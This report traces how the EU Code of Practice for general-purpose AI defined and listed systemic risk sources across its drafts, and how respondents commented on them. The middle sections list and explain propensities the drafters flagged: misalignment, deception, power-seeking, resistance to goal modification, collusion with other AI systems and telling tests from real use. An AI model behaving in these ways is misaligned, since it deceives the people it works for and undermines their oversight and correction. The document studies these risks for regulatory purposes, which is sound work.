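# How the list of systemic risk sources changed across the drafts of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

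## Why the AI Act called for a list of risk sources, and who wrote it

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models. Companies sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's AI regulation. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code over about nine months, publishing three drafts, and the European Commission released the final version on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models. An appendix to that chapter lists "sources" of systemic risk, meaning things a model can do, ways it tends to behave and conditions of its release that might contribute to very large-scale harm. Each draft had its own version of the list.

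### Which models, and what their providers owe

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes general-purpose AI models as versatile models, suited to many different tasks, on which developers in the EU increasingly build their AI systems. Most are subject only to transparency and copyright rules, but a few are also subject to rules on systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by three features. First, the risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Second, it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on the model and their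 customers.

Under Article 51, reprinted in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. Their statement on the final Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, and warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. A long list of things to examine is reasonable to ask of a dozen large firms, but it would be a heavier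 burden on hundreds of smaller ones.

The word "sources" comes from the Act itself. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources", whether the risks stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. A provider must therefore consider both whether its model could contribute to, say, a large cyberattack and what in the model, or in the way people get access to it, would make the attack possible. This duty applies to every such provider, and one that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change the wording of Article 55(1)(b).

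### What the Act asked the Code to contain

No article of the EU AI Act lists the sources of systemic risk; the Act left that task to the Code. *Article 56* requires the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI) and the AI Board (representatives of the member states) to aim to ensure that codes of practice identify the "type and nature" of systemic risks, "including their sources, where appropriate". *Recital 116* repeats this aim, calls the result a "risk taxonomy", and omits the words "where appropriate".

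Those two words gave the drafters a good deal of discretion, because they qualify the Code's duty to name sources, though not a provider's duty to look at them. The drafters had a clear mandate to write a list but almost no instruction on its length, its headings or how strictly signatories should have to follow it, so a much shorter list would also have satisfied Article 56.

The Code's drafters could draw on Recital 110 of the AI Act, which is unusually detailed. Recitals explain the reasons for a law and guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 110 first lists harms: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists conditions that influence those harms, including misuse,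 the model's reliability, fairness and security, its autonomy, its access to tools, "novel or combined modalities" (a modality is a kind of input or output, such as text or images), release strategies and "the potential to remove guardrails". It ends with concerns from international work on AI, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control over a model that does not follow human intent, models that copy themselves or train other models, and discrimination.

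Recital 110 never uses the word "source", but its middle group resembles an early version of the Code's list, and the first draft reused several of its phrases almost unchanged. Laura Caroli also wrote, in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the recital already hinted at types, nature and sources. But the drafters did the sorting themselves. For example, the recital lists self-replication among the risks, and the drafters moved it to the sources, as a capability.

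Caroli also explains why the EU used a code. The AI Act is product safety law, which normally relies on harmonised standards that European standards bodies take several years to write. The rules for general-purpose models were to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, and few companies in the field had settled practices to standardise. Lawmakers therefore chose a faster, looser procedure in which companies, experts and civil society work out the rules together until standards are ready.

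The drawback was that a code has weaker legal force than a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal obligations the standard covers, but a signatory of the Code gets no such presumption. Caroli expected the gap to narrow in practice, because the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The EU has since abolished that power. The amending regulation, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and concludes that formal approval is not strictly necessary. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

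### Type, nature and source

Article 56 mentions the type, nature and sources of risks but does not define these terms. The type of risk is what goes wrong, for example a fire in a block of flats. Its nature is how it goes wrong: the fire spreads within minutes, reaches neighbours who had no part in it, and does irreversible damage. Its sources are whatever might start or feed the fire, such as a frayed cable, oil left heating unattended, or a fire door wedged open. Inspectors look for frayed cables even though most never start a fire.

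The drafters changed their definition of "type" slightly between versions. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) used it for particular dangers such as cyber offence or loss of control. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), used it for five broad fields taken from Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It put the particular dangers that every signatory must assess in a separate list of "specified systemic risks".

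In the first draft, the "nature" of a risk meant the attributes that affect how a provider can assess and mitigate it, such as whether it builds gradually or suddenly and whether anyone intends it. The final Code lists three essential characteristics, which restate the Act's definition of systemic risk, and six contributing characteristics, which describe how a risk behaves, such as high velocity or difficulty of reversal.

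The first draft defined a source as an element that, alone or in combination, gives rise to risks, and it counted events, components and even people's intentions as elements. The final glossary replaces "element" with "factor" and requires only that a factor "might give rise to" systemic risk. This definition is better for a working list because finding a source in a model then gives the provider a reason to investigate without establishing that the risk is real. In the final procedure, a signatory compiles possible risks by type, analyses characteristics such as their nature and sources, and uses that analysis to decide which of them its model poses.

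### Capability, propensity and affordance

In every version the sources fall into three groups, and the names of the groups come from AI research.

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it ever does it unprompted. One example is finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software and writing the code to exploit it.

A propensity is an inclination to behave in a certain way. Two models may be equally good at finding software flaws, but one may report truthfully what it did while the other tends to hide steps from its user. The second has a propensity to deceive. The first draft defined propensities only by contrast, as model characteristics "beyond capabilities" that may cause systemic risk. From the second draft on, the definition refers to "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns".

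An affordance is something that the model's setting or configuration makes possible. The standard example is access to tools. In a chat window, the flaw-finding model can only describe an attack, but with a command line and an internet connection it may be able to carry the attack out without any retraining.

A provider has to test a model to learn about its capabilities and propensities, but a product decision can change its affordances overnight, and a careful assessment from the month before may no longer apply. Samwald and colleagues allowed for this by letting signatories use user access or affordances, among other things, to define when to carry out lighter, repeated testing.

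The groups are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Scalability moved from the capabilities to the affordances, and the range of modalities a model can handle moved from the affordances to the capabilities. The third group has also always included more than affordances in the strict sense, such as the number of people who use a model, which is a fact about the market. Its heading changed accordingly from draft to draft, so the neutral label "third category" is safer when comparing versions.

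### The drafters

The AI Office selected the thirteen experts from applicants to an open call and appointed them chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Here, "the Chairs" refers to all thirteen.

| Working group | Subject | Chair or co-chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
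| 3 | Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Working Group 2, led by Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, was responsible for risk assessment, including the taxonomy. The list of sources should not be credited to Samwald alone, because the chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 jointly signed the explanatory notes to the systemic-risk sections of the first two drafts. All nine are also named on the title page of the final safety chapter. These documents do not identify who wrote any particular item.

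Close to a thousand participants took part in the process alongside the Chairs. According to Caroli's figures for the opening plenary, academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of them, industry 21 per cent and model providers 4 per cent. Participants could speak in working group meetings and plenaries or comment in writing. The form for written comments in the first round, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), included questions about respondents' type of organisation, their working groups and the section they wished to address. Providers, as the main addressees of the Code, also met the Chairs in separate workshops. The European Commission scheduled the first of these for 23 October 2024, according to *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Member states followed the work through the AI Board. How much any of these channels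 influenced the text is harder to establish.

The AI Office supplied what the Chairs called "organisational support and legal advice", and at least one piece of its advice appears in the drafts. In an information box in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office noted that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that never sign the Code, and that the criteria for systemic risks and the lists of risks might therefore fit better in its own guidelines. It did not mention the list of sources, which comes directly after those sections in the draft.

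### The calendar

The consultation before the first draft drew 427 submissions, which Commission pages round to "almost 430" or "more than 430". A survey on the first draft drew another 354.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office opens the call for participants |
| September 2024 | Consultation closes with 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary, online |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft; comments due 28 November; 354 survey responses |
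| 19 December 2024 | Second draft; comments due 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft; comments due 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline passes without a final Code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |

The gaps between these dates affect how much anyone can infer from a change. The Chairs had three weeks between the close of comments on the first draft and the publication of the second, with 354 responses to get through. They said in their opening statement that where text had stayed the same, they might not have reached it yet. They had therefore not necessarily decided to keep an item that survived from November to December 2024. After the second round they had eight weeks. More than three months separate the last comments on the third draft from the final Code, and the Chairs published no further draft in that time, so the longest period of rewriting is also the least publicly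 documented.

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the Chairs missed it by ten weeks, and the Code appeared on 10 July. If no code was final by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. Providers' duties also began to apply on 2 August, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

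## November 2024: the first draft lists "dangerous" capabilities and propensities

The AI Office published the Chairs' first draft on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the opening plenary. The Chairs called the 36-page document "light in detail". Its Measures stated commitments in general terms, and Sub-Measures listed the steps for meeting them. The key performance indicators that were to accompany these were still almost entirely missing. Measure 6 contained the taxonomy of systemic risks, with the sources in part 6.3.

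Signatories would have committed "to draw from the elements" of the taxonomy when assessing and mitigating risk. They "will treat" the six listed types of risk as systemic, but they only "consider" the listed sources "particularly relevant". The Chairs also described the taxonomy as non-exhaustive and expected it to change. Sub-Measure 6.3 was therefore a starting list that did not oblige providers to test for every entry.

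### The definition of a source

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also calls sources "factors of risks" and "drivers of risks". It defines a source as an element that "alone or in combination" gives rise to risks. This closely resembles the definition in ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, where a risk source is an element that "has the potential to" give rise to risk (ISO, 2018). The draft leaves out "has the potential to", so its definition, read literally, covers only elements that do produce a risk.

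The examples in the definition are also confusing. Grammatically, "model theft" is an example of a risk. In the third category of the same list, headed "Model affordances and socio-technical context", theft of the model is a source. (That third heading did not include the word "dangerous".)

### The capabilities

The Chairs did not explain the individual entries, but most of the capabilities match ones already described in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). That paper proposed ways to test models for the most harmful abilities. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote it, were later among the thirteen experts who wrote the Code.

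| Entry under "Dangerous model capabilities" | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offensive, CBRN, and weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities | Finding and exploiting software flaws; helping someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping someone obtain or spread weapons |
| Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks | Acting without step-by-step direction; probably, running in many copies or at larger scale; picking up new skills |
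| Self-replication, self-improvement, ability to train other models | Copying itself to other computers; raising its own performance; building or adapting other AI models |
| Persuasion, manipulation, deception | Changing what people believe or do, sometimes by unfair means; making false statements believable and keeping them consistent |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting, strategising | Carrying out plans with many dependent steps; predicting events; finding a way to a goal when others are in the way |
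| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its surroundings, for example to tell a test from real use |

The six entries contain sixteen capabilities, some of which have many ordinary uses. Few people outside defence and security work need a model that can help build a weapon, but a logistics company would gladly pay for planning and forecasting. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out many generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, even though these could contribute to harm. The Chairs were less selective and listed adaptability to new tasks as dangerous, although it is close to what makes a model general-purpose.

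Directly under the heading, the draft qualifies the word "dangerous". It describes these as capabilities that "may cause" systemic risk, and signatories "recognise that many of these capabilities are also important for beneficial uses". A careful reader would have concluded that "dangerous" meant "worth checking for danger", but headings are often repeated without the text under them. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), a law firm's summary, correctly described the entries as attributes that "could lead to" systemic risks, but repeated "dangerous" and left out the sentence about beneficial uses.

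### The propensities

| Entry under "Dangerous model propensities" | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent and/or values | Acting against what people want from it or think right |
| Tendency to deceive | Actually misleading people, however skilfully or clumsily |
| Bias | Treating some groups of people unfairly |
| Confabulation | Producing plausible but false information |
| Lack of reliability and security | Failing unpredictably, or giving way under attack |
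| "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification, and "power-seeking" | Sticking to a goal, resisting attempts to change it, and gathering resources or influence |
| "Colluding" with other AI models/systems to do so | Working with other AI systems, presumably towards the ends in the entry above |

Here too, the draft says only that the characteristics "may cause" systemic risk. It has no matching sentence about beneficial uses, although one would have made sense for at least one entry, because people who give a model a long task generally want it to pursue the goal.

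The list joins two different concerns. Misalignment, power-seeking and collusion come from research on models that might act against the people in charge of them. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing for power-seeking, collusion and resistance to being shut down, under the name "alignment evaluations". Bias, confabulation and unreliability are mostly ordinary faults. A model can invent a court case without pursuing any goal, and every chatbot of the time confabulated to some extent, but the draft listed confabulation as a "dangerous propensity" alongside power-seeking. Shevlane and colleagues left incompetent performance of important tasks out of their paper because they considered existing kinds of evaluation the most relevant there. The Chairs had a good legal reason to include such faults, because Recital 110 of the Act lists model reliability, fairness and security among the conditions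 that influence systemic risk.

The Chairs put "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks, but not "deceive". The quotation marks may be there to avoid implying that a model has intentions like a person's.

### Where the word "dangerous" came from

Before the Chairs began writing, the AI Office had asked the public about sources of systemic risk in neutral terms. Its summer 2024 consultation form is available in *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the reply of the digital rights group Homo Digitalis. Question 11 offered eight possible "sources of systemic risks": the model's autonomy, its adaptability, its access to tools, its modalities, how its provider releases it, the potential to remove its guardrails, the amount of computation used in training, and the training data.

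The first draft includes all of the first six, with autonomy and adaptability among the dangerous capabilities and the other four in the third category. The Chairs dropped computation and training data. The form had presented both mainly as things that indicate or influence a model's capabilities, so they were less necessary in a list that named the capabilities directly. Most of the other capabilities were new as sources, although the AI Office had mentioned some of them, such as self-replication, under the types of risk.

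Shevlane and colleagues described capabilities as dangerous, which neither question 11 nor Recital 110 does. Their table of nine "dangerous capabilities" includes situational awareness, long-horizon planning, deception and weapons acquisition, all of which have counterparts in the draft. They also distinguished a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them for harm. The Chairs did not cite the paper, but its influence can be inferred fairly safely from the shared vocabulary and the two shared authors. This shows only where the term was in use, however, and other researchers were using it too. The draft went further than the paper by also calling propensities "dangerous", whereas the paper put testing for propensities under "alignment".

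### From a source to a decision about the model

Article 51 of the Act, not the draft's list, determines which models fall under the systemic-risk rules, but the draft was easy to misread on this point. RPC, another law firm, told clients in its summary, *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, that whether a model belonged in the category would depend on attributes such as dangerous capabilities or propensities.

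The lists mattered in practice because of Measure 9, on risk analysis. Providers would carry out this analysis as part of a Safety and Security Framework, the document in which each of them sets out how it manages systemic risk. Sub-Measure 9.1 asked them to work out the pathways by which a model could produce each systemic risk, and how probable each pathway was. The next three Sub-Measures dealt with the sources:

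- **9.2, mapping.** Providers identify the "potentially dangerous" capabilities, the propensities and the "other sources of risk" that may enable those pathways, and give "systemic risk indicators" for each.
- **9.3, tiers of severity.** Providers sort the sources they have identified into tiers. At least one tier must mark the point at which the risk would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards.
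- **9.4, forecasting.** Providers give best-effort estimates of when they expect to develop a model that triggers the indicators.

The draft gives no worked example and does not define an indicator, but the procedure might have worked like this. A provider considers how criminals could use its model to shut down hospitals. It maps the ability to find software flaws (a capability), a habit of complying when users disguise their purpose (a propensity) and access to a command line (another source). Its indicator for the capability is the share of previously unknown flaws that the model finds in a test. The lowest tier is explaining flaws that are already public. The highest is breaking into well-defended systems without help, which the provider considers intolerable unless it has safeguards in place. It then estimates that a model due in eighteen months will reach the highest tier.

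Much of the rest of the draft depended on that result. Measure 12 would have required providers to match each indicator or tier with safeguards strong enough to keep the risk below the intolerable level, and to describe how they would reduce it further. Where no adequate safeguard existed, they would have had to say so. Measure 13 tied the detail, timing and outside scrutiny of a model's safety report to the same indicators or tiers. Measure 14 would have required providers to set conditions for stopping development, or for withdrawing or deleting a model already in use. Measure 17 called for independent experts, especially at the high tiers.

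The idea of an intolerable level of risk had already appeared in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), which the Chairs named among their influences. According to the UK government, sixteen companies agreed to these commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The draft was more lenient. Under Sub-Measure 14.2, a provider whose own rules required it to stop could specify conditions for continuing, such as better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis.

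The Seoul thresholds apply to risks, whereas Sub-Measure 9.3 graded sources of risk. A source has no fixed severity. Persuasion may be a minor matter in a model with a few thousand users but a serious one in a model that writes half a country's campaign messages. Under the draft's definition, sources could also combine, and Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities. A provider that graded each source separately could therefore rate them all as moderate and miss an intolerable combination. Sub-Measure 9.1 offered some protection, because a pathway can include several sources, but grading the pathway was not part of 9.3.

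It is also unclear whether every source needed its own intolerable tier or whether one on a common scale was enough. A provider could fairly easily describe an intolerable level of help with biological weapons, but it is hard to imagine an intolerable level of "adaptability to learn new tasks".

Deleting the word "dangerous" from Measures 6 and 9 would have left providers with almost the same work. Sub-Measure 9.2 referred to "potentially dangerous" capabilities and 9.3 to "dangerous" ones, with no step in between for deciding which potentially dangerous capabilities were dangerous. But 9.3 also covered "other sources of risk", so every source a provider identified needed a tier. A provider could not have avoided this by arguing that a capability was only potentially dangerous.

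The label could still have affected how companies, journalists and courts read the results. If a provider reported its model's forecasting ability as a "dangerous capability", critics could quote the label against it, so its lawyers might prefer to identify as few such capabilities as possible. That would undermine a procedure that relies on providers to search thoroughly. The first draft never took effect, so this is a guess.

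### Flaws in the text

The most consequential problem evident from the draft itself is that the sources overlap with the types of risk they are supposed to explain. The draft lists cyber offence, CBRN, and persuasion and manipulation as types of risk in 6.1 and again as capabilities in 6.3. Other types are closely related to listed sources: large-scale discrimination to bias, automated AI research to the ability to train other models, and loss of control to autonomy and misalignment. A provider asked for the source of its cyber-offence risk could answer "cyber-offensive capabilities" without explaining anything.

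The taxonomy's entries on the nature of a risk (6.2) and its sources (6.3) overlap, so a provider following them closely would have written down some of the same facts twice. The two examples of "origin", one of the eight dimensions in 6.2, are model capabilities and model distribution. In 6.3, capabilities are the first category of sources, and "release and distribution strategies" is an entry in the third. Misalignment also appears in both places, under "intent" in 6.2 and as a propensity in 6.3.

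The draft lists deception both as a capability and, as "tendency to deceive", as a propensity. This is defensible because the two need different tests. Evaluators can test the capability by instructing the model to deceive and seeing how well it does, and the propensity by giving it ordinary work and seeing whether it misleads anyone. The draft would have been clearer if it had explained this difference.

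Scalability is harder to defend as a capability. How far a provider can scale up a model's use depends heavily on computing power, cost and the terms of access, none of which is something the model can do. The entry probably comes from Annex XIII of the Act, which sets out the criteria for deciding whether a model has systemic risk. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a point about benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities refers to "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks" and to the model's "level of autonomy and scalability". The draft puts the same three items in one entry, so the Chairs seem to have copied the Act's grouping as well as its wording.

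The last propensity on the list is "'Colluding' with other AI models/systems to do so". The words "to do so" make sense only as a continuation of the previous entry, on goals and power, which suggests that someone split one item into two and forgot to fix the ending. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, copied the entry into its own summary, including "to do so".

Most of these flaws are unsurprising in a document that thirteen people wrote in a few weeks, and the Chairs themselves attributed the lack of detail to a shortage of time. The drafters might have corrected them without outside pressure, which matters when judging who caused the later changes.

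### What the Chairs asked their readers

The draft contains boxes of "open questions" on points where the Chairs wanted help. The three questions about the taxonomy all concerned types of risk: which criteria make a risk systemic, which other risks should be prioritized for addition to the list, and how the taxonomy should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

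In one box, the Chairs asked what the severity tiers should be and whether a standard or consensus was already forming. They also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and "tier of severity" might seem to leave out probability. In the section on independent experts, they asked how to adjust the measures to different severity levels.

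None of the open questions contained the word "dangerous" or concerned the list of sources. The European Commission's feedback form repeated the questions on the types and the tiers, but under 6.3 it had only its standard fields. Respondents could choose one of four ratings, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator. The text boxes for these three answers held 500 characters each, a quarter of the space available for each copyright measure.

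Respondents with more to say about the sources could still upload a document or use the longer general fields, which included a question about how Measure 6 and the risk-assessment measures would affect providers' safety work. According to the European Commission, the Chairs also used interactive polls to question participants at the working group meetings in the week of 18 November. Some respondents went well beyond the printed questions. The digital rights organisation CDT (2024), for example, objected that the whole taxonomy favoured "theoretical safety risks" over current, evidenced risks to fundamental rights.

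## What respondents said about the first draft's taxonomy

Respondents published only a few of the 354 responses to the first draft. In these, they argued mostly about which risks the taxonomy should name and gave much less attention to the list of sources. At least five of the published responses relate to the sources. None of the five includes a request to drop the word "dangerous", which the Chairs removed three weeks after comments closed.

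### The survey and its limits

The European Commission's survey asked respondents to rate the whole draft on a five-point scale before they turned to individual measures. It had no specific question about the sources, so anyone who disliked an entry or a heading had to say so unprompted, in boxes that held about 80 words. In the longer general fields, the Commission also asked how respondents judged the taxonomy and the risk-assessment measures for open-source developers and small companies.

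Respondents could upload a longer document, but this only partly got around the limit. ACT, a trade association for app developers, filled in a version of the European Commission's form with a disclaimer at the top saying that respondents should repeat uploaded material in the text boxes "to ensure that the relevant Chairs engage with the content".

The Commission promised to keep the responses confidential, so the only public ones are those that respondents chose to publish. They don't show how common a view was among all 354 responses. The minutes of the Chairs' workshops with model providers were for plenary participants, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

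### Requests about the sources

Apart from ACT's, the responses that bear on the sources are these:

- Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its submission by a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models
- ACM Europe TPC's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), from the European policy committee of a professional society for computing
- Brundage and Ball's *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, by a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a research fellow at the Mercatus Center
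- ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), from a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI

| Respondent | The word "dangerous" | Entries in the list of sources | Factors outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Europe TPC | Say when planning and forecasting deserve it | No request | Limit the Code to development and release, or widen it openly to deployment |
| ACT | No request | Keep only foreseeable sources related to intended uses | No separate request |
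| ALLAI | No request | Add model concentration and homogeneity | Give them more weight |
| Hugging Face | Contrasts it with "high-impact"; no request | No request | Pay more attention to where and how people deploy models |
| Brundage and Ball | No request | No request | Exclude risks that developers cannot measure before deployment |

ACM Europe TPC objected that "long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising" was too generic. It noted that companies routinely use machine learning to forecast demand, at little risk, and asked that the Code explain when such a capability counts as dangerous. The example is imperfect, because a retailer's demand forecast usually runs on a small specialised model to which the systemic-risk rules would never apply. But the request was sound. The draft gave no way to tell a harmless level of capability from a dangerous one, so each provider would have had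 to set its own threshold. The committee also wanted human oversight to weigh heavily in judging whether a capability is dangerous. This confuses capability with oversight, since a model forecasts equally well whether or not anyone checks the result.

Hugging Face made a different point about the word "dangerous". It argued that three of the six listed types of risk mainly presuppose malicious users who exploit capabilities "sometimes described as 'dangerous' (rather than 'high-impact')". "High-impact" is the Act's own term, and it covers more. One of Hugging Face's examples is a system whose seller claims it can summarise a person's history and legal situation well enough to assign unemployment benefits. Few people would call that ability dangerous, yet mistakes could cut off thousands of claimants, and a provider that looked only for dangerous capabilities might never test it. This is a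 better argument against the heading than concern about reputation, although Hugging Face used it to criticise the choice of risks and did not ask for a new heading.

ACT argued that the Code should list only sources that are "foreseeable and reasonably related to the intended use cases" of the AI in question. It said that a catalogue of hypothetical or unlikely uses would benefit nobody. ACT gave nearly the same answer under types, nature and sources, and did not discuss any individual entry. The foreseeability requirement has support in the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk refers to reasonably foreseeable harm. The intended-use requirement would have removed much of the list, including weapons capabilities and the tendency to deceive, because no provider intends its model to help with nerve agents or to deceive its users. A general-purpose model also has no short list of intended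 uses to check against.

In the summary of its submission, BSA (2024), a software industry association, asked for risk assessments and audits to be voluntary, proportionate and in line with industry practice. The summary does not mention the sources of systemic risk. The Code could be flexible about methods and outside audits, but it could not make risk assessment voluntary, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires it.

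Of these respondents, only ALLAI proposed new entries. It wanted the third category to include model concentration (many people depending on a few models) and homogeneity (those models being similar). It argued that as fewer models inform more decisions, a bias or error in one of them spreads to many applications at once.

A made-up example shows why this belongs among the sources. Suppose a model for screening job applications wrongly rejects one suitable candidate in ten. If ten employers use ten unrelated models with that error rate, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a suitable candidate is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it treats the application the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Each model's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing a model alone would not reveal the difference.

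It is less clear how a provider would assess this, because it knows roughly how many customers it has but not which rival models share its own model's faults. The AI Office is better placed to find out, since it supervises all of them. ALLAI also listed concentration and homogeneity among the *types* of risk it wanted to add, so, like the draft, it named the same thing as both a risk and its source.

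ALLAI also proposed a formal channel for the public to report changes in a model's behaviour, such as deception or unexpected persuasiveness. These reports would have helped providers find risk sources that their tests had missed. A tendency that appears once in a million conversations is unlikely to show up in a few thousand test runs, but some user will encounter it.

### Can a provider assess what lies outside its model?

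Hugging Face's main complaint was that the taxonomy missed the most likely route to large-scale harm. As general-purpose AI becomes a kind of universal infrastructure, the company expected unsuitable or premature commercial use to cause more damage than malicious use. It cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a security firm's faulty update crashed computers around the world. Failures in AI-generated code could cause similar harm, depending on where the code runs and who checks it, so the company thought "an entirely model-level context-agnostic approach" would handle such risks badly. It also thought persuasion and manipulation depended too much on context to be meaningfully evaluated or mitigated at the model level, and had similar doubts about cyber offence and discrimination.

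It therefore recommended basing most of the assessment on "model-agnostic evidence", meaning evidence that does not come from testing a particular model. It argued that choices about training data and where to deploy a model typically matter more than small gains on a specific test. It also recommended that researchers outside the companies, perhaps under the AI Office's scientific panel, direct the work and that developers supply them with information.

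Brundage and Ball advised almost the opposite, that "less is more" in defining systemic risk and that the Code should count only risks a developer can reasonably observe in the model before deploying it. They doubted that any company or regulator could measure a model's negative effects on "society as a whole", and asked where one would even begin with "human agency". They also thought it unfair that the draft called for less comprehensive measures where a new model resembled others already in safe use. The first developer would have to take every precaution, while a later one could skip some, even if those precautions were the reason nothing had gone wrong.

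The two responses contradict each other most directly on persuasion, which Brundage and Ball included among the risks that developers can measure in advance. Both can be right if they mean different things by "persuasion". A developer can measure a model's capability to persuade, which the Code would call a source, by showing its messages to volunteers and recording how far their opinions shift. But the size of the risk depends on how many voters will receive such messages, from whom, and whether they will hear the other side, none of which this test measures.

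In some cases, testing before release is also a developer's last chance to address a risk. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run the model anywhere and remove its safeguards. Many models on Hugging Face's own platform have published weights. Their developers cannot control the context in which they are used, so the models' capabilities matter more, if anything. The draft also took more account of context than Hugging Face suggested. The Chairs acknowledged that providers can often assess a risk best by considering how the model might work inside a larger system, and Hugging Face itself praised the sub-measure on that subject.

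ACM Europe TPC raised the same difficulty as a question of scope. It thought much of the Code from Measure 6 onwards depended on how other companies deploy a model, though the Code was for the companies that supply it. It proposed either limiting the Code to development and release, or explicitly extending it to deployment and bringing more deployers into the working groups. The narrower option would be hard to reconcile with Article 55, which covers risks from a model's use.

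A provider can assess some sources in the third category much better than others. It decides whether a model has access to tools and how to release it, and it can count the model's users. It cannot measure how vulnerable a society is, but it can learn something about this from other people's work. For example, a provider worried about attacks on hospitals could read public reports on how many of them run outdated software. Without this information, it would rate a model's hacking ability as equally harmful against a well-defended bank and a hospital with outdated software.

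AI companies can therefore consider such factors, as Measure 6 asked. The problem was the severity tiers in Measure 9, because it makes little sense to ask an AI company at what point a country's vulnerability becomes intolerable. Brundage and Ball's objection applies more strongly to grading these factors than to listing them.

### Which risks the taxonomy should name

CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the taxonomy was not exhaustive but expected providers to prioritise the risks it named. Cyber offence and CBRN came first, although CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from existing technology. It found loss of control and loss of trust in the media too vaguely defined to evaluate. Discrimination came last, despite extensive research on bias in existing models, and was included only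 where it was "large-scale" and "illegal". Invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content were missing from the main list. CDT Europe therefore expected providers with limited staff to spend their time on speculative dangers and neglect those backed by evidence.

It asked the Chairs for four changes:

- to extend discrimination to any highly consequential decision, without the two qualifiers
- to add child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery
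- to add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance
- to order the list from least to most speculative, or state that the order meant nothing

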